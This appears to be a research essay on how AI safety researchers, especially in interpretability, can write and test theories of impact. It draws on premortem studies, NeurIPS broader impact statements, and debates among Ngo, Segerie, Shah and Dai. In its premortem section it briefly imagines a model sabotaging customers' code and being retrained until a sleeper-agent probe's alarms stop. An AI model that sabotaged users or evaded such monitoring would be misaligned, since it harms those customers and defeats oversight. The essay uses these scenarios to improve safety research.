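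Explaining accounts for only part of the drop in ratings. In the second experiment, people who only copied text lowered their ratings by 0.19, about half as much as people who explained a device. People may be more cautious when they answer the same question again. In studies without a comparison group, the measured effect of explaining includes this drop.

These results weaken the case for judging a theory of impact by how its author feels afterwards. An author who ends up less confident may have found a gap in the chain, or may just have become more doubtful in general. Recording confidence in each link before and after writing would help distinguish the two. If the writing exposed a particular gap, confidence should fall most at that link. A similar fall at every link looks more like general doubt. The author should also be able to name an assumption in the written theory that they hadn't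 noticed before, which is better evidence than any rating.

General doubt can still be useful if it makes people listen. In earlier work, Meyers and colleagues found that people who had failed to explain an economic issue moved further towards the consensus of professional economists than towards an identical consensus of ordinary people. This also happened when they had tried to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. An author might therefore be most open to criticism just after writing a chain, so that would be a good time to show it to a hostile reader. The comparison is imperfect because those participants heard a consensus of experts, and safety researchers often disagree about which links are weak.

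### Imagining that the plan has failed

A *premortem* is a more direct way to find the gaps. The leader of a project tells the team to suppose that the plan has failed spectacularly. Each member then writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including ones they would normally leave out to be polite. They read these out in turn, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein recommended the method in a 2007 article. *The premortem*, an online chapter that reviews the evidence for the method, describes the academic literature as thin.

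Klein's article cited one experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington in 1989. Participants produced about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the reasons, but Klein wrote that the technique increases the ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30 percent. The word "correctly" adds an untested bridging assumption, and readers of the article couldn't have known this without looking up the original study.

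Later studies tested the premortem. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. Neither change shows that the students' judgement improved, because they may not have been overconfident to begin with and their solutions may not have worked.

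Gallop and Bischoff (2016) put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse, and to recommend changes. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as good if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility.

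The premortem teams found significantly more good risks and proposed better changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams found serious problems that people on that project had missed, and the premortem teams found more of those too. With four to six people per team, there were 17 to 25 teams, or roughly ten for each technique if the researchers split them evenly, so the result needs repeating. But unlike the studies of confidence, this study compares what people wrote with what actually went wrong.

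This makes the premortem easy to recommend for a theory of impact. For the sleeper-agent probe, a team could imagine that a company ran the probe, released its model, and found a year later that the model had been sabotaging customers' code. Each member would write down a possible cause. One might say the alarms went to a mailbox nobody read, and another that the model had been retrained until the alarms stopped. The team could then add the assumptions behind these explanations to the chain.

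It may also matter that people write alone first. Klein describes a military project on software for planning air campaigns, in which a team member who had said nothing until the premortem pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. The anecdote comes from someone who promotes the method, but it shows how one team member can know about a gap that the written plan leaves out.

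The scoring is harder to apply to AI safety. Gallop and Bischoff's panel knew how the torpedo project had gone. A panel scoring the failures imagined for an AI safety project could judge whether they were plausible, but would have no record of which ones happen. A premortem could therefore list many vivid failures and still miss the one that matters, and nobody would be able to tell for years.

### When a conference required impact statements

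The experiments above used small, supervised groups. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, tried something similar across a whole field by requiring every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, covering positive and negative consequences for society. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

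The average statement was 169 words, and the median was 138. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had 4,337 words. About 10 percent of papers effectively opted out, which the conference allowed for work with no foreseeable application. The share was 25 percent for papers on theory and 1 percent for those on the social aspects of machine learning. In a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

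The statements were more positive than negative. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms for "positive" and "negative" and found averages of 4.6 and 3.6 per statement. For "strength" and "limitation" the averages were 1.3 and 0.6, and only 37 percent of statements contained any synonym for "limitation". They call this measure crude, since a sentence about medical uses can be positive without containing any of the words. But people who read the statements closely noticed the same tendency.

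Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, coded a random sample of 300 broader impact statements. Some authors discussed only benefits, and others declared that there were no harms ("no one is put at disadvantage from this research"). Some wrote at length about benefits and added a short caveat near the end. One such caveat was that their method, like any reinforcement learning method, might have military uses. That is hard to dispute, but it applies to every paper in the subfield, so readers learn nothing from it about this one.

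Greater efficiency was the most common kind of impact the researchers counted, appearing in 30 percent of statements. Bias and fairness came next, with 24 percent, while effects on jobs appeared in only 6 percent. Some authors connected efficiency to an outcome, such as lower energy use or access for researchers without expensive computers. Others described only the technical gain. For example, one group hoped to make a method "more tractable, efficient, and broadly applicable" but didn't say what would be better as a result. The conference had asked specifically about consequences for society, but these authors gave only the first step of a theory of impact.

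Other authors did supply a missing step. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe how a more robust system could keep people safe by making fewer errors in a self-driving car. Some authors argued that their work only improved existing capabilities, so anyone who wanted to misuse the technology could already do so. They played down a harm by pointing to an existing alternative, but the same reasoning would apply to the benefits, since people could already put the technology to good use.

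Many authors wrote shallow impact statements, which Ashurst and colleagues attribute mainly to incentives and guidance. NeurIPS required the statement but set no standard of quality for it, and said that it wouldn't reject a paper solely because of one. The official instructions were brief, and authors interpreted them differently. Some discussed only technical impacts on their field, and some considered only immediate effects, for example within six months. Researchers may also have reasons to mention minor risks and avoid those that threaten their employer. In 2021, after hearing that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist that includes whether the paper discusses potential negative impacts.

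Some people did benefit. Three-quarters of the theory papers included at least some discussion, although their authors could have opted out. Some surveyed authors who supported the requirement said the thinking had been the most valuable part. Of all respondents, 16 percent had asked someone else for help. The GPT-3 team included people whose main contribution was to analyse misuse, fairness and energy use.

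This evidence can't show whether writing a statement exposed anything to its authors, because nobody recorded what they believed beforehand and there was no comparison group of similar papers without statements. An author who left out a harm may not have thought of it, or may have decided not to publish it.

The experience of other fields is mostly a reason for caution about requiring a theory of impact with every AI safety grant application or paper. Safety researchers may care more about consequences than the average NeurIPS author did, but applicants for funding have an even stronger reason to stress benefits. A funder could reduce the problem by asking narrower questions that can't be answered by calling the work "broadly applicable", such as which assumption is least certain and what observation would refute it. The funder would also have to ensure that honest answers don't hurt an applicant's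 chances, because applicants who expect to lose funding for naming a serious weakness will name a harmless one.

### How someone could test the exercise on AI safety researchers

None of these studies tested people writing a theory of impact for AI safety research. The 2023 workshop on model internals was closer in subject, but it had no comparison group. It is therefore unknown whether the practice helps anyone choose better projects, and the argument for it relies on analogy with other fields and on what researchers say about their own experience.

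Organisers of a trial could borrow from the designs above by randomly assigning researchers to write out a chain, do a premortem, list reasons for their project or do nothing. Reviewers who didn't know which group each document came from would then count the bridging assumptions stated in it. To test whether people notice the assumptions that matter, the organisers could follow Gallop and Bischoff and use an old case. For example, they could describe Google DeepMind's plans for sparse autoencoders from early 2024 to engineers who don't know the outcome, and see which groups ask what a lower reconstruction error would be good for. A year later, the organisers could check whether participants had changed what they were working on.

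The size of the field limits what such a trial could detect. Let *d* be the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² ÷ d²

people. For *d* = 0.5, a moderate effect, that is about 84 in each group. For *d* = 0.2, which is around the size of the effects Meyers and colleagues planned for when they compared people's ratings before and after, it is about 525. Mechanistic interpretability has only hundreds of researchers altogether. A trial on specialists could therefore find out whether the exercise helps a lot, but not whether it helps a little, and the organisers would need students or engineers from other fields for anything finer.

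## What stays unwritten and how to bring it out

An author can write out every link, assign each a confidence level, and still omit the assumption that matters most. Some assumptions go unwritten because everyone the author talks to shares them, or because the author has only worked with one kind of model. Others are implied by a familiar word, or concern how the author chose the topic. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued twice that nobody can write down the most valuable uses of research in advance.

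### Premises that a whole field shares

People usually notice an assumption when somebody disagrees with it. If the author, the reviewers and the funder all work on interpretability, they are unlikely to question the premise that interpretability depends on.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, try to state that premise. Let M be the set of concepts a model uses and H the set of concepts people understand. The concepts in M but not in H are new to us, but we could learn some of them with effort and a good explanation. The authors call a concept *alien* if the model relies on it and no explanation could make it comprehensible to people. If A is the set of alien concepts, then

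A ⊂ M \ H,

and interpretability can work only if A is small or unimportant. They call this hope the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to a model's behaviour, and in its weak form they can understand most of it. Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", a term the authors leave for others to define.

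Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the weak form "load-bearing". They think that if it is false, interpretability researchers who want to make AI safer should consider working on something else. They say they offer no argument for it, and ask philosophers and complexity theorists to formalise and prove it.

No entry in Nanda's longlist states this premise. Segerie's critique mentions it in a point about alien concepts, borrowed from a well-known list of reasons for pessimism about AI. Someone looking for reasons the field might fail could therefore find it easily enough.

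The best evidence for the principle is probably the chess study by Schut and colleagues, in which grandmasters seemed to learn concepts from AlphaZero that were missing from human games. But the researchers kept only concepts they could teach to another AI system, so we can't infer from the study how many others were unteachable. The weak form also isn't enough for every theory of impact. Suppose a model misbehaves on one request in 10,000 and researchers can explain its behaviour on 99.9 percent of requests. The unexplained 0.1 percent is ten requests in 10,000, so it could include every case of misbehaviour.

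Researchers can adopt narrower premises along with their field's tools. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that using a sparse autoencoder means assuming that only a few features are active at a time and that the network represents them linearly. They warn that researchers can easily adopt the wrong theory if they believe they have none. A researcher may, for instance, think that a sparse autoencoder simply finds whatever features are in the network. Some popular designs also discard weakly active features, which assumes that a feature is rarely both weak and important. That assumption seems worth writing down for an audit, since a weak signal could be the only sign of a rare fault.

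To find a premise the whole field shares, an author can imagine that the field has failed for twenty years, despite good funding and able people, and look for a single explanation. A natural one is that the models used concepts nobody could learn. Asking what could go wrong with one project is much less likely to produce that answer, and tends to turn up problems such as a lack of data or time.

### Systems that don't exist yet

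Researchers can only experiment on models they have, so their results don't show which assumptions would fail for a new kind of model. *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)*, a funding proposal for research on the limits of interpretability, identifies two assumptions behind much interpretability work. One is that the structures researchers find inside AI systems will stay fairly stable as the systems become more capable. The other is that people can reliably use those structures to make claims about safety.

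These can fail separately. Suppose a probe works perfectly on today's models and a company then adopts a different architecture. The claim about today's models is still true, but the company may have to start again with a system more capable than the one its researchers understood. The proposal also covers companies that keep their designs secret, AI systems that help design their successors, and systems that modify themselves. In a milder case, the network stays the same but the company gives it new tools, which bring out abilities that nobody had seen.

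The second assumption can fail in an ordinary experiment. Researchers often switch off part of a network to test whether that part matters. The proposal cites work from 2023 in which other mechanisms in the network compensated for a disabled part. A researcher who sees little change might wrongly conclude that the part normally does nothing.

The evidence about new architectures is less alarming than the proposal's summary suggests. The summary mentions recent challenges in applying interpretability to Mamba, an alternative to the transformer design that most language models use, but a later footnote calls the results promising and says existing methods seem to carry over well. The author's concern that these methods may work less well on other architectures is reasonable but so far hypothetical.

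The proposal also reports that Leonard Bereska, who had co-written a comprehensive review of mechanistic interpretability, read its threat model at a conference afterparty and said, "Oh yeah, I hadn't thought of that". The proposal quotes this as evidence that the problem is neglected. It's only one remark, but it is a good example of how someone can know a field's methods thoroughly without having considered what those methods depend on.

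An author can check for this kind of assumption by listing the properties of current models that the method uses. A probe, for example, needs access to a network's activity and a signal that stays in roughly the same form. Someone who knows how companies build models can then say which of these properties a company might change next year. The author should also write down an expected result, then try the method on the most unfamiliar model available. Cooney and colleagues' tests on 31 models, and the probe that fell below chance on an unfamiliar kind of lie, show that results can be better or worse than expected. These tests can't cover a system that nobody has built, so part of the assumption will always remain untested.

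### Words that hide a step

In a comment on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Ngo wrote that the way to get safety by design is to understand what goes on inside neural networks. Another commenter called this equivocation, because "understand" can refer to many things. Some facts about a network are crucial to its safety, but many more are irrelevant.

The commenter compared the claim to a suggestion that the way to produce more superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, was to understand how they work, since people could then design one that was easier to manufacture. But scientists may never find a satisfactory explanation. Even if they do, designing a useful material is a separate problem that they could fail to solve for decades. They might also make progress without an explanation, by trying materials and recording what happens. Similarly,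 researchers who can explain how a network does something still have to work out how to build a safe one.

Authors miss this gap because the word "understand" applies on both sides of it. A researcher who has traced a circuit understands something, and so would people who could build a safe model. "We understand the model, so we can make it safe" therefore sounds as though it needs only one piece of knowledge. "Interpret", "detect" and "monitor" can cause the same problem.

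Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people always interpret a neural network at some level of precision, and add that they also have to choose how to measure that precision. A rough account may be enough to steer a model's behaviour, but a guarantee about that behaviour may need a much more precise one. An author who writes "we will understand the model" hasn't said how precise that understanding will be or how to measure its precision.

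The simplest check is to rewrite the claim without the word "understand". "We will understand how the model plans" might become "We will be able to predict, from its activity on the first line of a poem, which word will end the second line". That is a real achievement, but the author still has to explain how predicting rhymes would help anyone catch a dangerous plan. If the author can't find a replacement, the word was probably taking the place of a step in the argument that hadn't been written out.

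### Reasons written after the choice of topic

People often choose a project first, although a theory of impact reads as though its author started from a risk and worked towards the project. By his own reconstruction in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie had a background in mathematics and machine learning, asked himself "how can I recycle that?", and went into interpretability without many further questions.

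He suspected that others had done much the same. Of the 16 ARENA projects he counted, 14 were on interpretability, and interpretability hackathons run by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. The ARENA organiser replied that the projects were for engineering practice and that the course hadn't originally planned to push for safety topics.

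But the organiser also said that so many participants chose the same subject because they had spent a lot of time around researchers doing interesting interpretability work, and because it seemed a good way to learn engineering and get a feel for safety research. These are sensible reasons for choosing a student project, but they are not a theory of impact. If some of those participants later apply for grants to continue, they will be writing theories of impact for a topic they chose for other reasons. Another commenter had seen promising students take up interpretability largely because they deferred to the people and organisations that ran the training programmes.

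None of this makes the theories false. Someone with the right skills may do more good in a slightly less important area, and Google DeepMind's team openly recommends choosing problems by comparative advantage. The difficulty is for the reader, who learns little from a favourable account if the author would have written one in any case. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 30 percent of projects are worth funding, and that authors produce a convincing theory for 95 percent of those and 90 percent of the rest. After reading a convincing theory, a funder should put the chance that the project is worth funding at

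(0.3 × 0.95) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31.

The document has raised the estimate by one percentage point.

Authors have trouble noticing this in themselves because the reasons they find later may be good ones, and you can't tell from a reason when somebody thought of it. Separately from their reasons, they can record when they chose the topic, who was working on it around them, and what else they seriously considered. If they considered nothing else, they can pick the best project they didn't choose and write out its chain with the same care. A colleague who doesn't know which project the author prefers can then compare the two.

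### Uses that nobody can foresee

Ngo's objection is more fundamental because it applies even when an author has made every assumption explicit. In his 2023 comment on Segerie's post, he argued that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. He gave the examples of describing the applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and of Galileo trying to justify astronomy by its practical uses. He thought interpretability was the best bet for a principled understanding of how deep learning works, and that this was reason enough to recommend it.

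He also thought that safety researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and that most machine learning researchers make the opposite mistake of reasoning only forwards from what they can already do. He wanted safety researchers to reason forwards more, by looking for lines of work that give useful feedback and some understanding of how the world works.

Segerie answered that this "proves too much". Any field could claim to be the next electricity, so the argument can't help anyone choose between fields. He thought the only way to judge a research direction was to examine its particular plans and difficulties, including whether it might do more harm than good. Another commenter made a similar point, noting that the medieval inventors who kept trying to build perpetual motion machines couldn't foresee the result of their work either.

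Segerie is right about the historical examples. We remember electricity and astronomy because they succeeded, and a list of successes doesn't tell us how often open-ended research leads to anything. But Ngo also said that researchers hoping for a breakthrough should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where they can get rapid feedback from reality. Those criteria distinguish between projects, since attempts at perpetual motion got quick feedback and all of it was negative.

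In the same thread, people compared projects without predicting their uses. One commenter agreed that a principled understanding of deep learning was a good goal, but thought mathematical theories were a more direct way to get it. Interpretability would then help mainly by finding cases that the theories couldn't explain. Ngo doubted that such theories could connect neural networks to the real world. A third participant brought up a network that had learned to play Othello only from lists of moves. Researchers found that it had formed an internal picture of the board and used it to choose its moves, which several leading theories gave no reason to expect. A good written case for basic research could also discuss alternative methods and surprising results instead of predicting uses.

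Ngo returned to the subject in December 2025, in his comment on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*. Besides theories of change, he objected to the Google DeepMind team's emphasis on comparative advantage and on work that produces results within ten years. He asked readers to imagine Newton and Darwin considering only plans that they expected to work within a decade.

His larger worry was that a generation of safety researchers had settled for small improvements and no longer aimed at the kind of understanding that could solve the problem. Older researchers who had despaired of that goal at least knew what they had given up, but newcomers might never consider it. He regarded the DeepMind team's approach as considerably more principled than his main targets, and later said he had probably conflated two different complaints when he called the attitude "marginalist".

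Rohin Shah replied that some people do this kind of work because they believe it can substantially reduce the risk. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who believes such improvements could be enough should generally prefer them. But Shah doesn't entirely side with detailed planning, since in 2023 he had compared his own bet on new affordances to Ngo's view, though he also wanted practical tasks along the way.

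Wei Dai, another participant, agreed that curiosity often drives important science, but suggested that it was also the main driver of AI progress until perhaps the last few years, and so helped create the danger. He was reluctant to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity without a strategy, because some safety problems are hard to see and work that overlooks them could do more harm than good. He said his own early interest in cryptocurrency might also have been harmful on balance.

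Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand thinking, but the field put that aim on hold when it turned to scaling deep learning and chasing measurable results. On this account, the danger came from too little curiosity. Ngo conceded that it is easy to fit history to such a theory afterwards, and this also applies to Dai's version.

Potts, who argues that interpretability gets too little credit, lists several uses it has already had outside its own field. In 2013, researchers used a new method for tracing a network's decisions to find a leading image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a rival type of architecture. Another finding improved image models. These examples support Ngo's claim that understanding pays off, but they all improved performance. They also fit Dai's worry,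 because better performance isn't the same as lower risk and may increase it. An author who relies on unforeseen uses therefore needs a reason to expect them to favour safety.

The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights might come from undirected exploration. Its members agree that some of the field should work this way but disagree about how much. They expect that the field already does too much of it, because many researchers enjoy it most, so they think the next researcher should usually move towards practical tasks. If *The pragmatic interpretability trap* is right that measurable results drive out understanding, a laboratory that wants both may have to set aside time for work that nobody judges by a benchmark.

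**How much to write, and when.** Ngo's position implies writing very little about applications before the work starts. The researcher would describe the puzzle, say why it is deep, and explain how experiments would quickly correct a mistaken idea. They could wait until there is a discovery to write the chain from it to lower risk. Segerie would want that chain before anybody commits to the project, along with an argument that the project's benefits outweigh its harms. Shah's approach needs a short statement of the new ability the project might create and a task to try it on, both of which the researcher revises as new abilities appear. Dai's worry suggests spending more of the early effort on possible harms, even when the benefits are too vague to write out.

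I'm wary of one rule for all of these cases, but how much an author writes can depend on what they are asking for. A two-week exploration needs only a paragraph, while an application for three years of funding to reduce catastrophic risk needs the whole chain, because it claims that the work will reduce that risk. An author who wants the freedom of basic research can reasonably ask for it, but should then present the project that way and let the funder decide how much basic research to support.

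### Three checks and the evidence for them

**An outsider restates the chain.** The author gives the written chain to someone from another field, preferably someone whose job appears in one of its links. The next day, that person writes down from memory what happens at each step, without using the author's technical terms. For the sleeper-agent probe, someone who approves model releases might write, "The tool gives each customer request a number. When the number is high, somebody phones me." She might then ask how high the number has to be, who phones, and what she could look at before deciding. The author should mark every step she left out, added or changed, and wait until she has finished before explaining anything, because a spoken explanation would help her understand without fixing the document.

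**The author denies each link in turn.** For each one, the author assumes that the earlier links held and this one failed, then writes a few sentences explaining how. For the link to the model a company wants to release, the author might write that the new product passes each job between several models, and that the harm arises only from how their work combines. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe this limit of methods that explain one network at a time. If the same cause breaks several links, those links probably share a premise, which deserves its own line. The author can deny only links that are already written down, so this step works best after the outsider has found some of the missing ones.

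**The author records what would end the project.** The record needs an observation, a date, and the name of somebody outside the project who will look at the result. It might include, "If by 1 March the probe still scores below 0.6 on models trained to lie, we'll stop and work on something else." Google DeepMind's team does something similar with exploratory work, setting a time limit in advance and aiming to learn within about two weeks whether a direction is promising. Researchers who still have no task to test their ideas on may extend the limit, but the team recommends doing so only once.

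It is easy to list only risks that could never count against the idea. The summary of *Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities (MoSSAIC)* lists three: the existing literature may be too thin, the theory may be hard to formalise, and six months may be too short. Any of these could stop the author from finishing, but none would show that the threat was smaller than claimed. A better risk to list would be finding that current methods transfer easily to several very different architectures.

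The evidence for these checks, and for the others suggested above, is uneven:

| Check | Status | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the method on unfamiliar models | Evidence from AI safety research | Experiments have found both successful and failed transfer |
| Denying each link in turn | Indirect evidence | Teams that did a premortem found more good risks in one small experiment, but nobody has tested the link-by-link version |
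| Replacing words such as "understand" with concrete steps | Indirect evidence | Explaining a mechanism lowers people's confidence in their understanding, though not only for the thing they explained |
| An outsider restating the chain | Reasonable proposal | Anecdotes, such as Bereska's remark and the question after Segerie's talk |
| Recording what would end the project | Reasonable proposal | The DeepMind team's experience with time limits, without a comparison group |
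| Imagining that the whole field has failed | Reasonable proposal | Its similarity to a premortem |
| Writing a chain for the project not chosen | Reasonable proposal | No direct evidence |

An author with only an afternoon should probably start with the outsider check, even though the evidence for it is weak. It takes one other person and about an hour, and it is the only one of the three main checks that doesn't depend on the author already suspecting where the problem is.
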